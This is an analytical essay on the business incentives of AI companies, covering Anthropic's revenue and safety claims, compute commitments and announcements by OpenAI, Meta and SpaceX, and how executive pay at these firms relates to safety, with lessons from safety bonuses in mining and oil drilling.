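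A subscriber pays the same fee however much she uses the product, and heavy use takes more computing power, so the most profitable subscriber is one who seldom logs in. In 2025 Anthropic cut the number of requests its subscribers could make for a given price. About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, so OpenAI must either earn money from the rest or bear the cost of serving them. Brockman's memo on revenue gives staff more reason to show advertisements to the users who don't pay.

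Alphabet's token count is the figure least connected to whether people benefit. It rises when a model reasons for longer before answering, and when Google places AI answers above search results for people who did not ask for them. Investors may still find it useful as a measure of demand on the company's data centres. Using it as a target for engineers would reward them for building long-winded models.

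Amodei's preferred business model has risks that he did not mention to Kahn. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each, so refusing a request from one of them to relax a safeguard would be expensive. Business customers' interests also differ from the public's. A bank wants a model that keeps its data confidential and does not make up figures, but it has much less at stake in whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

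Revenue also includes money from customers who misuse the product. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If that share applies to the first nine months, it amounts to about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Finding and banning these customers lowers revenue, so a slower enforcement team would make the company look more successful for a while.

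### The argument that commercial success serves safety

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products, so the company has had to explain its own sales more than most. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic wrote that commercial success pays for research on the most capable models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. It added that commercial success also brings competitive pressure, and that the company must be willing to give up that success if its mission requires. In November 2026, Amodei spoke to investors of addressing the risks while having "a viable business at the same time", as quoted in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

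Revenue funds safety research, some of which requires access to a strong model that costs billions to train. But it also funds the next, more capable model. Whether the world ends up safer depends on how the company divides each additional dollar and how much its progress spurs its rivals, and total sales don't show either.

The second half of the defence is that safety attracts customers. Amodei told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability", and a Salesforce executive said that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company towards Anthropic because they thought its model more secure. Kahn attributes Claude's success mostly to its being better than its rivals at tasks such as writing code, and customers who chose it for that reason would have come anyway. The claim is also truer of some kinds of safety than of others. Customers want a model that resists manipulation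 by outsiders, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to work on that even if it cared only about money. Only the first half of the defence can justify research that no customer asks for.

It is hard to judge how much influence a company gains from its sales. In late 2025, when Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was near $10 billion, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, was publicly accusing it of exaggerating dangers to get rules that suited it. Anthropic had supported a California law that the administration disliked, which required developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic risks.

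### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of Claude. Anthropic, whose contract was worth up to $200 million, refused to drop its restrictions against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Fiegerman notes is usually for foreign adversaries. Anthropic said this could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue, since contractors might have to stop using its models. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours and said the terms contained similar limits.

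By the test for a costly signal, this is better evidence than any statement in a prospectus. Officials had threatened the label before the deadline, so the executives knew they were risking far more than the $200 million contract. Risking the contract alone would not have shown much, because it was worth little more than 1% of the $14 billion run rate Anthropic had announced that month.

Anthropic avoided some of the expected cost. Claude went to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend, and by May Anthropic's run rate had reached $47 billion, according to Fortune (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Anthropic still described the legal fight as continuing in its October filing, possibly because it had brought a separate challenge in an appeals court in Washington. A company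 interested only in growth could conceivably have foreseen the good publicity and refused too, though that seems a strange gamble with billions of dollars.

The episode supports the commercial argument in one way, because Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon thanks to revenue from elsewhere, and a start-up that depended on the Pentagon could hardly have done so. The same demand from one of those five largest customers would be a harder test. The refusal also concerned what a customer may do with a finished model, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would delay a model, or stop building stronger ones, while its rivals carried on.

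In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who has followed the company closely, found its prospectus discouraging. In his reading, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would slow the development of the most capable models only if the whole industry did so. He also thought its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, since the company told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Lawyers write prospectuses with disappointed shareholders in mind, so a cautious tone about sacrificing profit is unsurprising. Still, if he is right about the plan, Anthropic thinks it needs to do the research that many safety specialists consider most dangerous in order to stay in business.

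### Money and mission among the staff

Anthropic's legal form gives it some protection from its shareholders. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty leaves executives a lot of discretion, and they need employees who will accept decisions that cost money.

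Amodei has reportedly worried about this. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports, citing Axios, that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would be unhappy. The question probably works better for showing newcomers what the company expects than for screening them, because the right answer isn't hard to guess and some applicants pay over $4,000 for interview coaching.

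Anthropic also warned investors that staff who joined for its safety mission might lose morale or leave if they thought it was not living up to its values. That risk gives executives a commercial reason to keep their promises, at least the ones employees can check. But the company listed its shares in November, and in early December they traded about 45% above the offer price. Employees who hold shares now have a small financial reason not to argue for delaying a launch, since a delay could reduce the value of their own savings and their colleagues'.

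## Why do AI companies announce targets for computing power?

AI companies usually announce their targets for computing power, or compute, themselves, whereas their revenue targets mostly leak. On 21 January 2025 Altman appeared at the White House with President Trump, Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. They presented Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, whose revenue in 2024 was less than $4 billion.

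A leader may want that much compute because the company needs it. But a large amount of compute is also easy to boast about, and a company that trails on users or revenue can still lead on data centres.

### What the numbers count

Companies usually state compute as electrical power, in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. According to figures from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by the billing-software firm Ordway Labs, the first 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at xAI's Colossus data centre drew about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each, and two later generations drew about 2 kilowatts each. So a gigawatt runs roughly 770,000 of the older chips or 500,000 of the newer ones. The newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so two data centres of equal power can have very different computing capacity.

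Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. A commitment is a contract to pay for something later, such as ten years of rented computing. Built capacity means chips that are already installed and powered. A company can look small on one of these measures and very large on another. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

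### Why more compute helps

In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Amodei measured how language models improve with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as training compute rises:

loss ∝ (compute)^−0.05

Training a language model with ten times the compute reduces its loss, a measure of prediction error, by about 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the pattern held that far. Small reductions in loss have come with large gains in what models can do, so developers have had good reason to keep paying for more compute. How they use it also matters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that a model trained on far more text, with about the same compute, outperformed an earlier model with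 four times as many parameters.

Compute also limits how many customers a company can serve. Friar wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt each year. The steady ratio doesn't prove that more compute brings in more revenue, because a company with more customers also buys more chips.

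Anthropic's accounts are better evidence that the shortage is real. The company told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, Global Data Center Hub reports. According to Rijo, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter turned into a loss of $567 million. Short-term compute costs more than capacity reserved in advance, so Anthropic probably would not have bought it only for show.

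### Stargate, from headline to running machines

The Stargate plan was for 10 gigawatts at a cost of $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The partners said they would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Elon Musk replied the next day that they did not have the money.

Six months later, in July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced an agreement for 4.5 gigawatts. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had contracted to pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years. By the end of September, the first two buildings were working at Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site. The developer had designed them for a little over 200 megawatts, in a complex planned to reach about 1.2 gigawatts. So eight months after the 10-gigawatt announcement, OpenAI had a contract for 4.5 gigawatts and working buildings designed for about 0.2.

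Some of this gap is the time it takes to build, since the plan had more than three years left. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had already passed the 10-gigawatt goal, but it was counting capacity it had secured, and a company can secure capacity before construction starts.

Other OpenAI announcements changed more. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent, a plan to negotiate a contract, to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of its chips. The following February Nvidia instead invested $30 billion as an ordinary shareholder. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI's commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The second figure covers fewer years, so the change isn't simply a cut, but investors who had heard only the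 first would have had a very different idea of near-term spending.

### Meta and xAI

Meta publishes a forecast range for the year's capital expenditure and revises it every quarter. Its numbers have tended to grow. In January 2025 it forecast $60 billion to $65 billion for that year, and it ended up spending about $72 billion. Its forecast for 2026 started at $115 billion to $135 billion, and in April it raised both ends by $10 billion. Because Meta later reports what it spent, anyone can check a forecast of this kind within about a year.

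Zuckerberg's larger promises are harder to check. He announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Ohio for 2026 and another in Louisiana that could grow to five gigawatts. At a White House dinner in September 2025 he told Trump that Meta would spend at least $600 billion in the United States by 2028. A microphone then picked up his apology to Trump: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with". He later explained that he had briefed the president on a figure for 2028 and a higher one for the end of the decade. Meta could conceivably meet the pledge. If it spends about $135 billion in 2026, it would need to spend a little under $200 billion in each of the next two years. But the exchange suggests that Zuckerberg chose the figure partly to suit Trump.

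xAI has built quickly. Ordway Labs quotes SpaceX's account of installing the first cluster at Colossus in 122 days, the first at Colossus II in 91 and a second there in 64. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison is generous to itself, because at Colossus it reused the shell of an existing factory. In January 2026 Musk called Colossus II the world's first gigawatt training cluster. The prospectus gives about 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March for Colossus and Colossus II together, so he was ahead of his machines.

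### Why reports of Anthropic's total disagree

On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) put the company's future compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. Two days later, Mowshowitz put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Both figures came from the prospectus, but Anthropic had left the total blank, so each is the sum of a different set of contracts.

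The $417 billion covers agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to 20 years, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Forlini says Anthropic signed them on 31 December 2025, but it probably signed them later, because the year-end figures in Global Data Center Hub include only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

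A reader can get near $800 billion only by adding three other figures: $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June, the $321.4 billion of leases and about $245 billion of obligations added since. They sum to $832 billion, although Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts cloud purchases separately from chip leases and gives two more totals. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the missing figure on 2 November. Anthropic raised the total again eight days later, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

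| Total | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements starting in 2026 or 2027 | Hoffman and colleagues; Forlini |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus Google chips for 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | All compute commitments in the October filing | Mowshowitz |
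| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total, 2 November | Sean |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total, 10 November | EconoTimes |

The company's total leaves out the Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost another $125 billion to $150 billion. Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

Of the full $900.9 billion, Anthropic must pay only about $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and roughly half falls due after 2030. *Anthropic, Amended*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), classes $213.8 billion as conditional or terminable, meaning that the payment depends on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or that the contract allows someone to end it. Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, and at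 that rate the full $900.9 billion would last about 23 years.

Anthropic's deal with Amazon did not shrink between the announcement and the contract. InterCapital, an investment firm, summarises the April 2026 terms as more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts. Sean found a minimum of $110 billion in the filing, and Anthropic has to pay the difference if it uses less. The five gigawatts, however, is still an upper limit.

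### What a commitment does to later decisions

Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it, while most of its customers can cut their spending at short notice. Kahn quotes the company's warning to investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A compute target therefore creates a revenue target a few years later, even if the leaders who signed the contracts cared only about research.

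The contracts also make it more expensive to slow down. The payments due over the next year average $5.9 billion a month. If Anthropic stopped training new models for a month because a safety test had gone badly, it would still owe that money. It would not waste all of it, since it has more customers than it can serve and could use the spare chips to serve them or to do safety research. The pause would cost much more if Anthropic also had to withdraw its best-selling model, because it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

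EconoTimes reports that Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. If it buys too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. This suggests the commitments are less reckless than they look, although outsiders can't check how Anthropic drew up its scenarios.

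### SpaceX's metric and Amodei's preference

SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, had to tell investors which numbers it uses to run its business. Its June prospectus listed two key business metrics for rockets (mass carried to orbit and launches) and two for satellite internet (subscribers and average revenue per subscriber). For its AI segment, it listed only "Nameplate Compute Draw".

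Ordway Labs reproduces the filing's definition of the metric, in which SpaceX multiplies the number of chips installed in its data centres at the end of a period by their power draw, leaving out cooling and other overheads. SpaceX cautions that the result "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization". The newsletter Charting the Rubicon, using the same filing, shows the metric rising from almost nothing at the end of 2023 to 1.0 gigawatt in early 2026. SpaceX also disclosed that 1.9 million people pay for its Grok plans, but did not make that number a key metric, although it made the number of satellite subscribers one.

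If SpaceX set its staff a target for installed capacity, they could reach it with chips that nobody had switched on, and a gigawatt of old chips would count as much as a gigawatt of new ones. The number also stays the same when SpaceX rents its chips to another company. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips. At 1.3 to 2 kilowatts each, they would draw between 0.4 and 0.65 gigawatts, or around half of the capacity that SpaceX had installed by March.

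That deal makes the metric look more sensible, because a company that rents out data centres might well report gigawatts, just as a hotel company reports how many rooms it has. The rent comes to $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI segment's revenue in 2025. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz puts that revenue at $3.2 billion and the segment's capital expenditure for the year at $12.7 billion. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) also presents the purchase of xAI as a way to put computing satellites into orbit, and part of Musk's share award depends on orbital data centres.

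Amodei has reportedly said that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. This fits with Forlini's report that Anthropic told investors it wants to keep improving its ratio of revenue to compute costs. In the second quarter of 2026, the company had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, a ratio of about 2.1. In the third, it had $17 billion in revenue and spent $9.9 billion on compute, and the ratio fell to about 1.7. Idle chips lower this ratio but don't affect nameplate capacity.

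The contrast is weak evidence about the leaders' character, because each company has chosen a number that makes it look good. Anthropic leads OpenAI on revenue and rents most of its data centres, while SpaceX has a small AI business and very large data centres. Amodei's preference also hasn't stopped Anthropic from signing some of the largest compute contracts in the industry.

### Status and its rivals

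AI companies' need for computing power explains why they sign contracts better than it explains why they announce targets. Anthropic can get chips without announcing a target. Some of its deals appear mainly in its suppliers' paperwork, which Cape Fear Advisors reviewed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. One example is a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, recorded by the data-centre company TeraWulf. Publicity might still help a company secure supply if a utility or local government is more willing to build for a famous customer. But the lenders who finance data centres want a signed lease, so a target announced before any contract exists gives them little to lend against.

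Investors are a more likely audience. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* points out that SpaceX wanted the market to value it mainly as an AI company and attributed 93% of its potential market to AI. Yet the AI segment supplied only 6.7% of revenue when Morningstar excluded advertising on X, SpaceX's social network. Fast-growing computing capacity supports SpaceX's pitch much better than revenue does. This explanation works less well for Meta. Its shares fell 11% in a day in October 2025, after it announced a large tax charge and said that spending would grow faster in 2026, but it later raised its spending guidance anyway.

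Compute also attracts researchers, who need it for their experiments. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that the people he was recruiting wanted to manage few people and have as many chips as possible, and he promised them the most compute per researcher in the industry. But recruitment is probably not the main purpose of the targets, because companies usually quote total compute, much of which goes to serving customers, rather than compute per researcher.

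Companies may announce targets to deter rivals. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 that a company can discourage rivals by building capacity in advance, if it can't easily undo the investment. Rivals also have to know about the investment, which would explain the announcements. But a letter of intent doesn't meet Dixit's condition, because a company can easily back out of it, and a company trying to keep competitors out would not rent them its chips. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, and so do Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all sell their own AI models. Every company discussed here has kept expanding, so the announcements have not visibly discouraged anyone so far.

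Status is harder to identify as a motive because a leader seeking it would behave much like one trying to impress investors. Musk's claim to have the first gigawatt cluster looks like a bid for status, as does Zuckerberg's readiness to use whichever figure the president preferred. But status also helps companies raise money and hire people, so a leader could want it for practical reasons.

Internal documents would help most in explaining why companies announce these targets. If managers had to report gigawatts every week but not how busy the chips were, size would look like the goal. A target for cost per token or revenue per unit of compute would suggest that the company needs the computing power. The timing of announcements could also help. Announcements meant for investors should cluster before funding rounds, with smaller targets when shareholders object, while those meant to deter rivals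 should follow binding contracts. A leader who cared about rank would quickly respond to a competitor's larger target by announcing a larger one, even with no new customers to serve.

The best test of why a company builds computing power may be what it does when it has chips it doesn't need. Morningstar describes the capacity that SpaceX rented to Anthropic as dormant, which suggests that xAI had built more than Grok could use. Musk may simply have overestimated demand, which is easy to do when ordering chips a year or more ahead. The next stage of Colossus II is to add more than 400 megawatts. That was an ordinary investment if a tenant had already signed when Musk approved it, but if he approved it before then, while existing chips stood idle, neither scarcity nor customer demand would explain the decision well.

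## What are the executives of AI companies paid for?

SpaceX has tied Elon Musk's pay to its plan for data centres in orbit. Executive pay is good evidence of a company's priorities because the board has to decide how much money to attach to each goal. Listed US companies explain their top executives' pay every year in a proxy statement, and companies about to list do so in their prospectus. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft have published these disclosures for many years, while SpaceX and Anthropic published their first in 2026. OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish them.

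### How Meta scores a year

For 2025, Meta gave its top executives four priorities. Two were to "Build awesome things" and "Make our business successful". The others were to make headway on the societal issues that its business raises and to tell the public about its work. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), none of the four had a weight or a target. After the year ended, a committee of independent directors looked at the results and chose one percentage for the whole company. A formula then gave each executive's bonus:

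bonus = earnings for the year × target percentage × company score

Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had these figures. Working back from his salary and bonus gives the score for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $985,385 | $999,039 |
| Target percentage | 75% | 200% |
| Company score | 125% | 115% |
| Bonus | $923,799 | $2,297,789 |

His bonus was two and a half times the previous year's, although the company's score had fallen by ten points. The committee had raised the target percentage because Meta paid its executives less cash than similar companies did, so the increase had nothing to do with the four priorities.

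The committee attributed the 115% score to a 22% rise in revenue, 3.58 billion daily users, progress with wearable devices and the rebuilding of Meta's AI programme with newly hired researchers. It named no result on societal issues, but it said it had considered all the priorities, so it may have judged them without writing the judgement down. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. In the proxy statement, the lead independent director says the board oversaw the company's work on youth safety. A reader cannot tell whether the chatbot document or the youth safety work affected the score.

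If the committee had taken ten points off the score because of harm to children, Bosworth would have lost about $200,000, or 0.9% of his total pay of $22 million.

Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year, with no bonus or new shares. But he recommends the other executives' pay to the committee, which also consulted him and the chief financial officer, Susan Li, about the priorities that decided bonuses, including Li's own. Meta can take back incentive pay only if it has to correct its accounts. Its yearly pay review found no plans that might encourage staff to take unnecessary risks, but the review covered only risks to the company.

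### Shares and options

In 2025, 84% of Bosworth's pay came as restricted stock units, which are shares that Meta promises to give him in instalments as long as he stays. The units have no performance condition, though they are worth more if the share price rises.

In March 2026 Meta also gave Bosworth, Li and two colleagues 653,865 options each, as Chen and Yu describe in *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, so it is worth using only when the market price is higher. These options last five years and have exercise prices from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12. Meta's market value would have to rise roughly sixfold, or about 43% a year for five years, to reach the top price. Each executive's options would then be worth about $626 million. Chen and Yu, who work for the pay-data firm Equilar, call such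 awards rare for anyone below the chief executive. They note that Tesla's similar awards to Musk also required operational milestones, whereas Meta's depend on the share price alone.

Stock options can make a gamble attractive to executives even when it is bad for shareholders. In a made-up example, Meta's shares trade at $620 and its executives choose between two plans. The cautious plan would certainly take the shares to $1,000. The risky plan has equal chances of taking them to $1,600 or $100, an average of $850. Shareholders should prefer the cautious plan, but it would leave an executive's option to buy at $1,116 worthless. Under the risky plan, the same option would be worth $242 on average.

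Bosworth also received 79,324 restricted stock units in March, which would lose an average of $150 each under the risky plan. He would still gain on average from the two awards combined if more than about 49,000 of his options had the lowest exercise price. This calculation leaves out any dislike of risk, the shares he already owned, and the effects on people outside the company. If the risky plan were the early release of a model that might help criminals, the harm to their victims would reduce his pay only through the share price.

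### Musk's award

SpaceX paid Musk $54,080 in 2025, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* (KSL, 2026). In January 2026, SpaceX's board granted him a billion restricted shares in 15 equal instalments. To receive them all, he has to raise the company's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people (Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026)).

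Musk received another award of roughly 300 million shares, which also depends on market value and on data centres in space. SpaceX set the goal for these data centres at 100 terawatts of compute a year. That is 100,000 times the roughly 1 gigawatt SpaceX had installed in March, and nearly 30 times the average output of all the world's power stations. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, values the two awards at $650 billion to $700 billion if Musk meets every goal.

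Goals this distant probably have little influence on what Musk does next month. They are better evidence of what he and his board want SpaceX to become. The goal they chose for the AI business is an amount of computing power, and none of the published conditions concerns the safety or even the quality of its models. The board seems unlikely to have imposed the award on him, since he held 85.1% of the votes before the company listed.

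### Anthropic's equal pay

Anthropic pays its seven co-founders the same. Gerut reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, each received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which the company raised to $1.4 million in July 2026. Each also received about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units in 2026. She estimates that each sibling's grants would be worth about $505 million if the company were valued at $2 trillion, somewhat below its value in early December. The other five founders do not appear in the pay tables, but their holdings match closely enough to suggest that they received the same.

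A compensation consultant told Gerut that paying Anthropic's founders equally was unusual, but it fits the multitask model rather well. If a company paid the founder in charge of computing power for gigawatts and the founder in charge of policy for something vaguer, each would have a reason to neglect whatever the company didn't measure. Equal pay removes that problem, though all the founders still have an incentive to raise Anthropic's share price.

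Gerut and KSL both report that the restricted stock units had two conditions. Anthropic had to go public, and the founders have to stay. Neither mentions a condition on safety. The listing condition gave the founders a reason to want Anthropic to go public, though a small one compared with the shares they already owned.

Anthropic's governance makes it easier to add a safety condition to executives' pay than it would be elsewhere. A trust has the power to elect most of the company's directors, and Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. But the directors who oversee executives' pay have a financial interest in the company. 张 reports in *Anthropic七位创始人近乎平分股权，IPO后持股价值或高达2000亿美元* that the chair of the compensation committee is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A company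 that he owns with his wife bought about $10 million of Anthropic shares within weeks of his joining the board. The other member, Yasmin Razavi, is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds have invested $777 million in Anthropic since 2023. Investors often sit on such committees, and shareholders usually welcome them. But such a committee is likely to notice a fall in the share price sooner than a decline in the quality of safety testing.

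### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published no bonus plan, so outsiders do not know what targets its executives must meet or whether any of them concern safety. The tax filings of its non-profit parent show that Altman received about $76,000 in 2023. That year he told the US Senate that he owned no shares in the company, which is unusual for a chief executive in this industry. He can still gain from OpenAI's deals through his other investments. When the online forum Reddit went public in March 2024, he and his funds held nearly 9% of it, and two months later Reddit agreed to supply OpenAI with content. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the agreement.

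Other OpenAI staff hold a lot of equity. Muppidi and Mascarenhas, in *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire*, reported that the company's stock-based pay rose more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion. That was more than OpenAI's revenue that year. So whatever Altman's own motives, many of the people who carry out his decisions gain when the company's valuation rises.

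Alphabet paid Pichai $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for personal security, according to KSL. Another pay figure that companies must publish, which includes changes in the value of shares he has not yet received, was $213.9 million. More than half of the large award he received in December 2022 depended on Alphabet's shareholder returns compared with those of other large US companies. That year, Alphabet also introduced a bonus of up to $2 million for several other executives, tied to its social and environmental goals. None of these terms mentions the safety of its AI models. Alphabet has not reported the pay of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, so there is no public record of what his bonus depends on.

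### Microsoft's security bonus

Among large AI companies, Microsoft, which sells AI tools to businesses and is a large shareholder in OpenAI, comes closest to tying executive pay to safety. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the break-in had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July a third of the individual part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on security. The company also added security to every employee's performance review.

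Security counted for a third of the individual part of Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's bonus. The individual part had been 30% of the bonus, and revenue and operating income decided the other 70%. If that split stayed the same, security decided a tenth of his bonus. In the year to June 2025 the bonus was about $9.5 million and his total pay was $96.5 million, so security would have decided about 1% of his pay.

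Nadella also asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and it cut the payment roughly in half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, since most of it came in shares.

The condition may still have had an effect, because directors have to ask about security once a year and executives have to prepare an answer. Schein would have expected that attention to matter more than the money. But the condition is about protecting Microsoft's products and systems from attackers, and it leaves out most of what AI researchers mean by safety, such as whether a model deceives its users.

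### What happened when other industries paid for safety

Tying executives' pay to goals other than profit has become common, but there is little good evidence on its effects. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach, Ormazabal and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries. The share that tied executives' pay to environmental, social or governance (ESG) goals rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies that adopted these goals tended to improve afterwards on measures such as carbon emissions, but not in their financial results. The goals may not have caused the improvement, since a company that has already decided to cut emissions may add them to its pay plan at the same time.

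*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined roughly the hundred largest US companies and found that, where a company disclosed the weight of its environmental, social and governance goals, they typically determined only 1.5% to 3% of the chief executive's pay. A company can give such goals much more weight after a disaster. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people, BP announced that it would base its bonuses for the last quarter of that year only on safety and the control of operating risk.

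Safety bonuses can go wrong, as they did at Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig. A quarter of its executives' bonuses depended on safety, measured by the rate of recordable incidents and how severe they could have been. Nine of the 11 people killed in the 2010 explosion were Transocean employees. Yet the company told shareholders that, by these measures, 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance", and it paid executives about two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus. After a public outcry, they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. Transocean had applied its formula correctly, but the rate counted the 11 deaths as a few incidents among many, so they were outweighed by a low number of minor injuries.

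Staff can also lower an injury rate by not reporting injuries. Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed workers doing packaging jobs at three industrial plants. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% had lost time or had to restrict their work because of one. Some workers feared reprisals. Managers acknowledged that their wish to reach a goal of no reported injuries created obstacles to reporting.

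Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) found a similar pattern using a different method. They compared the injury logs of 38 construction companies with medical claims on a shared insurance scheme, which the companies had less control over. Companies where workers thought safety was taken seriously left 47% of eligible injuries out of their logs, and those with a poor safety climate left out 81%. A company with a poor safety climate could therefore have had almost three times as many injuries as one with a good climate and reported the same number. A board that based bonuses on the logs would then have rewarded both equally.

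In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's operator was a subsidiary of Massey Energy, which had regularly advertised its low injury rate. US mine inspectors later concluded that the mine had had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the operator had reported.

Executives also have to weigh a safety bonus against the pressure to please investors. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them. Managers who were close to the forecast probably cut safety spending or increased workloads to reach it. It therefore seems unlikely that 1% of an executive's pay would protect safety work in a quarter when the other 99% depended on the share price.

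Publishing safety records may improve safety more than tying executives' pay to it. In 2010 a US law began requiring publicly traded mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines the law did not cover, and found that inspectors' citations and injuries fell by more than a tenth. Productivity also fell slightly, which suggests that the mines were working more carefully. The fall in citations is stronger evidence than the fall in injuries, because inspectors write the citations and managers cannot leave them out.

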